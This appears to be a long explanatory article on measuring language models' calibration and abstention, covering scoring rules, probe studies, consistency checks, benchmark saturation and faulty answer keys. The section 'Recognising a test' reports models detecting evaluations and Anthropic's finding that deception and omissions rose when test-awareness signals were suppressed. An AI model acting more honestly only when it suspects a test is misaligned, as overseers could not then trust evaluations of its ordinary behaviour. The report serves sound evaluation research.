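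The scoring rule also assumes that declining costs the user nothing, when in practice they may have to spend time looking for the answer elsewhere. If this costs *d* points, answering pays when

*p* > (*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L*).

When a wrong answer loses 3 points, deducting 0.2 points for declining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 70%. A smaller deduction suits a model that can search the web, because "I don't know" can then prompt a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had little knowledge but often declined to answer, could work well in such a system. It would frustrate someone with no other source.

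### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

A fixed penalty tests the model's choices at only one confidence threshold. A model could choose well for people who want any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but badly for people who need to be 90% sure. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score, which covers every threshold at once. The model must state its confidence as a percentage, and the score estimates how much people would gain or lose by using that percentage to decide whether to accept the answer.

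Suppose a large group of users has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A user with threshold *t* gains 1 point from accepting a right answer and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points from accepting a wrong one, which is the penalty that makes *t* the right threshold. If the model states confidence *s*, users with thresholds at or below *s* accept the answer, and the rest ignore it and score 0.

When the answer is right, a share *s* of the users gain 1 point each, so the average gain is *s*. When it is wrong, the average result is the sum of the losses over all the thresholds up to *s*:

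−∫₀ˢ *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*).

BAS is the average of these scores over all questions. Its maximum is 1, and a model that always gave 0% confidence would score 0.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 |

A model gets the best score on average by reporting its confidence *s* honestly. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope with respect to *s* is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is below *p* and negative when *s* is above *p*, so the expected score is highest at *s* = *p*. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

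The four invented models from the discussion of the Brier score all got 70 of 100 questions right, but their BAS scores differ. Model C, which was calibrated and gave its right answers higher confidence, scores 0.44. Model B, which always said 70%, scores 0.34, and model A, which always said 90%, scores 0.21. Model D separated right answers from wrong ones as well as C did, but always stated at least 95% confidence. It scores −0.02, so users who took its percentages at face value would have done slightly better to ignore the model.

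Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, on three sets of questions. All twelve had positive scores on multiple-choice medical questions and negative ones on SimpleQA. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and had a BAS of −5.06. A score that low is only possible if it gave many wrong answers with more than 99% confidence.

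BAS also showed differences between models that other measures did not. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had similar accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and expected calibration error (0.681 and 0.688). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence.

Asking Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, and using the most probable one, raised its BAS from −2.97 to −0.25. Adjusting its percentages to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions raised the score further, to 0.02. The adjustment prevented most of the harm from overconfidence, but the percentages were still little help in picking out the right answers, since a model with Llama's accuracy would also score 0.02 by stating 19.4% confidence in every answer.

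By default, BAS assumes that users' confidence thresholds are evenly spread. Half of users would then accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right, and only a tenth would insist on more than 90% confidence. That is an odd assumption to make about people who consult a medical chatbot. The method allows a different spread for such cases, but scores based on different spreads would not be comparable.

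Like the log score, BAS is sensitive to extreme errors. A single wrong answer at 99.99% confidence loses 8.2 points, more than eight perfect answers can make up for. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to score agents, warns that one such error can dominate the result. Wu and colleagues found that BAS and the log score were highly correlated, since confident errors largely determined both. The two differ more on underconfidence. A right answer given at nearly 0% confidence receives an enormous penalty under the log score, but under BAS it scores close to 0, which is the score for an abstention.

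## Whether a good score shows that a model knows its limits

A model that declines the right questions, or gives its wrong answers lower confidence, will do well on these tests. It is tempting to conclude that such a model knows what it doesn't know. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The model holds information about whether its own answers are right.
- Its confidence on the test comes from that information, and not from some other clue that gives similar results.
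- The information is also available on questions unlike those in the test.
- The model expresses doubt in the same way when nobody is testing it.

There is good evidence that models hold some information of this kind. A high score can't establish the other premises, because a model could get the same score by other means.

### Evidence that models can judge their own answers

Much of the early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model answered a question, and the researchers then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when this probability was above 50% than they were overall. On short-answer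 questions, it judged an answer better if it also saw several of its other attempts. For example, when judging "James Monroe" as the third US president, it might also see "Thomas Jefferson" and "John Adams". Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before answering it. A model attempted each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct attempts became the target for its prediction. The trained model's predictions also responded to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Its prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although this training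 had not included any articles.

The predictions carried over only partly to other tasks. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Neither version of the training included the school maths problems.

| Task | After training on trivia | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
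| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration carried over less well than discrimination. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and it gave low predictions for nearly all the missing-word questions.

### Training on a calibration reward

Developers can also reward a model directly for stating accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q*. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

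*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

This is the usual reward for being right, minus the Brier penalty. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which leaves *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

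Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score would bring this problem back, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

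Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
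| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The fall in expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA overstates the gain in self-knowledge. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 62% confidence would have an ECE of about 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence helped only modestly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that help may have come from detecting that a paragraph was missing, which is useful to a reader but reflects the prompt rather than what the model has learned.

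RLCR also improved calibration on the six other tests, lowering ECE from the original model's 0.40 to 0.21, but that is still a large error. When the model gave several different answers to the same question on these tests, its confidence in them could add up to well over 100%, even though only one could be right.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) studied what ten small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) learned from this kind of training. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. They answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning.

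For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers. A model's accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its output consistency was a measure of how concentrated its probabilities were:

consistency = 1 + (Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)/ln *M*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i* and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option gets all the probability, whether or not it is correct. For example, a model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 1% and a consistency of 0.88.

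The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering, using a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. They tested the predictions on whole topics left out of the training, including philosophy and ophthalmology. The models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy before training (0.04), while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 after it. Some of the improvement may be due to the switch from stated percentages to a probe.

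The training target was accuracy, but on the academic and medical questions the predictions followed consistency more closely. On medical topics left out of its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was lower.

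In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the test questions, multiplications by a one-digit number, were much like the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in its training. When the researchers gave academic and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. Models trained on academic or medical questions showed this pattern on every test.

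To check whether similarity explained the difference, Yax and colleagues measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the training questions. As the distance grew, the models' predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more. The models began to follow consistency early in training. Those trained on academic or medical questions later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions, but not on the topics left out of training.

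Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency carries over because it is a property of the model's own state, which exists for any question. Accuracy has to be learned topic by topic, much as an outside observer could learn a model's weak subjects from its past results. To rule out that the probe was only reading the answer probabilities at the end of the network, they repeated the experiment with a probe in the middle. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55. They still followed consistency, but the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

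A developer who trains and tests a model on similar questions could therefore get excellent scores that don't carry over to other kinds of questions. The experiment covered only small models and multiple-choice questions, and larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. The confidence a model states may also have a different basis from the output of a trained probe. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right.

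### When a model repeats the same error

In the lighthouse example, the model gave the wrong year, 1931, in eleven of twenty runs, and the variation was a sign that the answer might be wrong. If the model had instead learned 1931 from a widely copied guidebook, it might have given that year in all twenty runs. A system that used consistency to measure confidence would then assign its highest confidence to a wrong answer.

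Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to two models from different families and generated three extra answers to each question. All three extra answers matched the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement between answers separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.79 for the two models, while stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that agreement lacks, though seventeen errors are too few for a precise comparison.

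*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a case that is even harder for consistency checks. Llama 3.1 8B made mistakes on questions about scientists even when it could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.53. A checking program with access to the scientists' profiles reached 0.99, so the errors were easy to find with outside evidence.

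A method developed mainly at MIT uses other models as the outside evidence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate two quantities:

own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

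Total uncertainty minus own uncertainty measures how much the model disagrees with the others beyond its own variation. Suppose the lighthouse model always says 1931, while four other models always say 1931, 1928, 1928 and 1934 respectively. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when the years match and 0 when they differ, the model's own uncertainty is 0 but its total uncertainty is 0.75.

The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own uncertainty on every task, with gains of up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, where consistency alone can't tell right answers from wrong ones, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones.

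Models can disagree without any of them being wrong, since two good summaries of an article may differ. They can also agree on a mistake. If all four of the other models had learned from the same guidebook, total uncertainty would be 0 and the mistake would go unnoticed. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, separating the gaps in models' knowledge that comparing a group of them can reveal from those it can't. Even when the method works, the combined system's better score doesn't show self-knowledge, because the original model is no better at recognising its own mistakes.

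### Learning which kinds of question call for doubt

A model could also get a good score by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a test's 500 yes-or-no questions and 40% of its 500 questions about dates. It states 80% confidence on every yes-or-no question and 40% on every date question. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.71, slightly better than the RLCR model's on HotpotQA. But on the date questions alone its AUROC is 0.5, because it states the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

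*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls such clues question-side shortcuts. Using them shows awareness of the question, not of the model's own knowledge. A predictor that relied on them might wrongly indicate that a model knew nothing about Abraham Lincoln, just because the model usually got that type of question wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions of its own success reflect what it knows or only how hard a question is. They compared two models with the same design but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. If the predictions reflected only difficulty, each model should have been about equally confident on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. One model's average prediction was 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those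 it got wrong. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

Later evidence for self-knowledge is weaker. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. Each model predicted the other's results about as well as the other did itself. A model with private knowledge of its own correctness should have been better at predicting its own results.

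But such comparisons could miss real self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that models tend to get the same questions right, so one model's record is a good guide to another's. The comparisons can also suggest self-knowledge where there is none. When one model predicted its own results better than an outside model could, it was also better at predicting other models' results, so it may just have been better at predicting results in general.

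There is some evidence that wording doesn't explain all hedging. *HalluHard* (2026) used identical wording for questions about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. GPT-5.2 abstained more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on the obscure items. Since the wording was the same, the model must also have been responding to the particular item. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend, so reasoning doesn't reliably increase abstention.

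### Recognising a test

A model may also be more careful when it recognises that it is taking a test. Exam-style questions are easy to recognise, and AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If a model is less careful in ordinary conversation, its score will overstate how often it admits doubt there.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a safety report published with the model), the model was right 79% of the time when the UK's AI Security Institute asked it to distinguish tests from real use, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also found the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, although another set of results suggested the opposite. Reading what a model writes is not enough to rule out such awareness. In about 5% of the training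 episodes that Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of being graded, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

When Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signals associated with being tested, deception and important omissions became moderately more common. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. If so, some of the honesty that tests measure may be absent in ordinary use. But in one case, suppressing a meaningless signal as a control reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the test-related signals did. The changes in behaviour may have come from disturbing the model rather than from making it less aware of the test, and if so, the experiment doesn't show how honest the model is when it doesn't suspect a test.

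Anthropic says it trains all its models to avoid claims they can't support, and Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on several honesty tests. The company found no sign that the model's awareness of being graded had made its outward behaviour worse. It also monitored pilot deployments, which provide evidence beyond test results. It rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

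These results mostly concern whether a model is honest about its work, rather than its stated confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration tests. Recognising a test can make a model hedge more, but it doesn't help the model identify which of its answers are wrong. It can therefore distort abstention rates and average confidence more than AUROC, unless the model also works harder on questions it recognises as a test.

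### When reliable confidence is enough

People who use a model may not care where its confidence comes from. A weather forecast is useful if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, whether or not the forecasting program knows its own limits. Consistency can likewise be a good enough basis for confidence. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed consistency but were still a fair guide to accuracy. People may also rely on something like consistency. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that people's confidence in what they perceive reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

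This argument holds if the user's questions resemble those in the test. Suppose a hospital tests a model on a thousand of the hospital's past questions and finds that the model's stated percentages are accurate. The hospital can reasonably rely on them for new questions of the same kind, even if the model has only learned which kinds of question call for doubt. Ownership bias, a model's tendency to be more confident in an answer when it appears in the model's own turn, would matter little if the hospital had measured and corrected for it.

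The argument fails on unfamiliar questions, where the clue that predicted accuracy in the test may no longer do so. Suppose the hospital's model gives 95% confidence whenever its answers are fully consistent, and 95% of those answers are right in the test. If it learned about a rare disease from outdated sources, its answers about that disease might be just as consistent but only 60% of them right. The model would still give 95% confidence and be overconfident by 35 points. Giving 40% confidence for every date fails in the same way on local history questions if the model gets only 10% of those dates right.

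The trained models have made this kind of error in both directions. The RLCR model was still overconfident on tests other than HotpotQA, while Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model became too cautious on a test of filling in missing words. A user therefore can't tell from a good score on familiar questions whether to adjust the model's confidence up or down on unfamiliar ones. The user also can't rely on the model to flag unfamiliar questions, since it may state the same percentage for them as for familiar ones.

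## Why a test of self-doubt runs out of room near its ceiling

A test can only rank models that get different scores on it. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, chance affects their scores more than differences in ability do, and a better model can't score much higher than the rest. Tests of self-doubt are especially prone to this because most of their information comes from wrong answers, and good models give few of them.

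### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, they call the test stagnated. A better training method may spread out five models stuck at 40%, but it can raise the scores of five models at 99% by at most one percentage point.

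Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the amount of noise in that gap. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and the test has *n* questions, the noise is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*],

and the index is

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

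Of the 60 text-based tests studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The share of saturated tests rose from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four tests had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger *n* in the formula lowers the index for any given gap.

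The figure of 29 is less reliable than it looks. The formula divides by √*n*, where ordinary statistics would divide by *n*, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to *n*, the tests kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band (there are five). The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturated tests from those on which progress has stalled.

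A test's real ceiling may be well below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorted tests by type and found that the highly saturated maths tests all had near-perfect top scores, while two sets of ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, levelled off much lower. Majumdar explains that some questions leave out information that determines the expected answer, and a larger model can't recover that information.

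SWE-Bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, is a current example of a test with almost no headroom. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%, each with a margin of error of about half a point. On the hard version of the test, Opus 5 scored 98.0% and the other two about 92%, a gap of about six points that was not visible in their scores on the full test.

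### Why small gaps disappear

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and one gets 97% right while the other gets 96%. Both scores would probably change a little with a different 500 questions of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that change. For a score *s* on *n* questions it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or about 0.8 points for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.8² + 0.9²), or about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 1-point gap. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they call it real, and a 1-point gap would need about 2,700 questions to meet that standard.

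This calculation treats the two scores as independent, which is a little pessimistic. If the better model's 15 errors were all among the other model's 20, the two would differ on only five questions, and the better model would have got all five right. Luck alone would make all five favour the same model about one time in 16. If the models mostly miss different questions, comparing them question by question hardly helps.

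As scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the noise does. Suppose one model makes a fifth fewer errors than another. If they get 50% and 40% of questions wrong, it takes about 200 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. If they get 5% and 4% wrong, it takes about 3,400, and at 0.5% and 0.4% it takes about 36,000.

### Good doubt and no doubt score almost the same

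If a model gets every question right, full confidence is correct every time, so even a model with no capacity for doubt will get a perfect calibration score. As accuracy rises towards that point, there are fewer questions on which doubt would have been the better response.

The table uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, to show how quickly the benefit of expressing doubt shrinks as accuracy rises. It compares a model that always states 100% confidence with an equally accurate one that always states its true accuracy.

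| Accuracy | Always says 100% | Always states its accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 0.3000 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 |
| 90% | 0.1000 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| 98% | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |

If *a* is the accuracy, the first model scores 1 − *a* and the second scores *a*(1 − *a*). The difference is (1 − *a*)², the square of the error rate, so a tenfold drop in the error rate makes the difference a hundred times smaller.

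A model can do better than stating the same confidence every time by working out which of its answers are shaky. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right. It gives 50% confidence to 20 of its answers, half of which are wrong, and 99% to the rest, of which ten are wrong. That is impressive self-knowledge, since half of its errors are among the 20 answers it doubted most. Its Brier score is 0.0149, compared with 0.0200 if it had given every answer 100% confidence. But a model that always states 100% and gets 985 right scores 0.0150. Five more right answers improve the score about as much as that self-knowledge does, so near the ceiling a better Brier score is mostly a sign of better accuracy.

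The same thing happens on tests of abstention. On a test like AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a model that knows 50% of the answers scores 0 if it always answers and 50 if it declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. For a model that knows 98%, the two scores are 96 and 98. Perfect judgement about when to decline therefore adds 50 points to the first model's score and 2 to the second's.

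AUROC, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, does not converge like this, because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong, but it is harder to measure when errors are rare. With 20 errors in 1,000 answers, there are 19,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but every pair includes one of the same 20 errors, so one unusual error affects 980 pairs. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 then has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with about 0.014 when 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If a new model raised the true AUROC to 0.85, the improvement would be nearly three standard errors of the difference with 300 errors from each model. With 20 errors from each, it would be about one, which is too small to be confident that the new model was better.

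A model may also correct the mistakes it was unsure about but still make the ones it was confident about, so its AUROC can fall even as its accuracy improves.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have moved some way toward the ceiling. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the test's 2,500 expert-level questions, and models give a percentage confidence with each answer. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and human reviewers considered only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models had failed to answer correctly.

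Texas A&M University (2026) gives first scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80% at launch. This calibration error is a variant of expected calibration error that takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranges from those early scores to a top accuracy of 54.8%. The last column below is a rough calculation of the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

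| Position on the leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second highest | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third highest | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| A model listed since 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Lowest accuracy | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

Calibration error falls from 89 to 39 between the least and the most accurate model. Higher accuracy alone could account for this drop, since a model that was always certain would have gone from 97 to 45 just by getting more questions right. The most accurate model's error is only 6 points lower than if it had always been certain. The model at 20.3% accuracy had a lower calibration error than the most accurate one, even though it got far more questions wrong.

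The models in second and third place are almost equally accurate, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. HLE can still separate a fairly well-calibrated model from a badly overconfident one because both get more than half the questions wrong and so should often be unsure. At 98% accuracy, a model that was always certain would have a calibration error of only about 2, so overconfidence could not produce a 31-point gap.

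HLE is not saturated by accuracy either. The top five scores run from 54.8% to 44.5%, a gap of about seven ordinary standard errors. (The saturation index, with its √*n*, still comes to 0.34, which counts as moderate. This seems too high for a test with such a clear leader.)

### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that the center keeps correcting and updating. Scale Labs describes it as a test for researchers to move to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. That ceiling exists because some official answers are wrong. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%.

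Many of HLE's answers are wrong, though the exact number is still uncertain. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which compared the official answers in those two subjects with published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

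In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. (Some corrections affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores.) They then retested models on the text-only questions. The figures below are for questions where they had changed the problem or the official answer.

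| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70 | 28 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 35, about what would happen if its stated confidence had stayed the same. On many of them the model had apparently been right, and rightly confident, but was scored as overconfident because the answer key was wrong. Across the whole exam, its calibration error fell less, from 45 to 36. Models' confidence did seem to reflect some of the faults. Correcting faulty wording in a problem raised their average confidence by between about 2 and 11 points.

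The corrections may favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used several models to help find suspicious questions and propose repairs, which could have pushed the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Most of the researchers also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the gains were similar for models from other companies.

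The way HLE chose its questions probably made the problem worse. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong official answer, and the models used as a filter can correctly answer 90% of them. The models miss 95 of the 950 sound questions, and those 95 go into the exam. So do nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because the models' correct answers don't match the key. About a third of the resulting exam then has a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5.2 did better on the corrected questions (52%) than on the corrected exam as a whole (43%), since some of the corrected questions were never very hard.

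Even a carefully made test can contain wrong official answers, which distort its results near the ceiling. Suppose 10 of 1,000 official answers are wrong, and a model makes 10 real mistakes elsewhere. The model appears to have made 20 errors, but 10 of those answers are correct. It has no reason to doubt them, so it is as confident in them as in its other correct answers. If its AUROC on real mistakes is 0.80, the test will measure about 0.65, the average of 0.80 for the real mistakes and 0.50, or chance, for the mismarked answers. The model could raise its score on the mismarked questions only by doubting correct answers.

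### Leaked questions

Questions can also end up in a model's training text, or a model with web access can look them up. Scale AI removed questions that were easy to find by searching and keeps a private set of similar difficulty to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a blocklist for HLE, presumably to stop the model from finding the answers online.

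When test questions leak into a model's training data, its measured calibration improves along with its accuracy. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence but gets only 60% of new questions right, which makes it overconfident by 30 points. If half of a test's questions leak and the model gets all of those right, its accuracy on the test rises to 80% and its overconfidence falls to 10 points. On questions it hasn't seen, it is still overconfident by 30 points. Some of this improvement is legitimate, because a model should be confident in an answer it has memorised, but the leaked questions no longer test how it behaves when it has to guess.

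### Questions without an answer

A model also needs doubt when a question has no answer, though the argument so far has assumed that it needs doubt only when it might get an answer wrong. However much a model knows, it can't summarise an attachment nobody sent, and it has to admit that. Such questions therefore seem to offer a test of self-doubt that still works however accurate models become.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked it to do things such as run code or read a file without giving it the tools to do so. The other referred to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. Opus 4.8 did better on the missing tools than every earlier Claude model in the comparison. On the missing references, it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and worse than Claude Mythos Preview, though the margins of error overlapped. Anthropic built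 the missing-tools set from prompts that Opus 4.6 had failed, which partly explains that model's lower score.

These tests also have a ceiling, because a model can learn which wording signals that something is missing. A model that has learned to ask for an attachment when the prompt mentions one that isn't there will handle every prompt of that kind. Asking is the right response, and it helps users. But the same model might not notice that an engineering problem leaves out the load on a beam, because nothing in the wording signals the omission.

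These questions also can't replace tests of calibration. Their correct response is always the same, so they don't show whether answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The assumption that doubt requires possible errors is therefore too strong for abstention, but it still holds for degrees of confidence.

### Rare confident errors

A model that makes no confident errors in 300 answers might still make them regularly. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is barely compatible with a rate that high. As a rule of thumb, a run of *n* answers with no confident errors is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that answered a million questions a day would make 10,000 confident errors a day.

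Two models with very different error rates can easily tie on a 300-question test. A model that errs in 0.5% of answers has a 22% chance of making no mistakes, and one that errs in 0.1% has a 74% chance. The log score doesn't solve this problem, because a single confident error can dominate it, so the result depends on whether one of these rare errors occurs.

### Claude Opus 4.8's perfect scores

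Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, reports several honesty tests on which the model made few or no mistakes.

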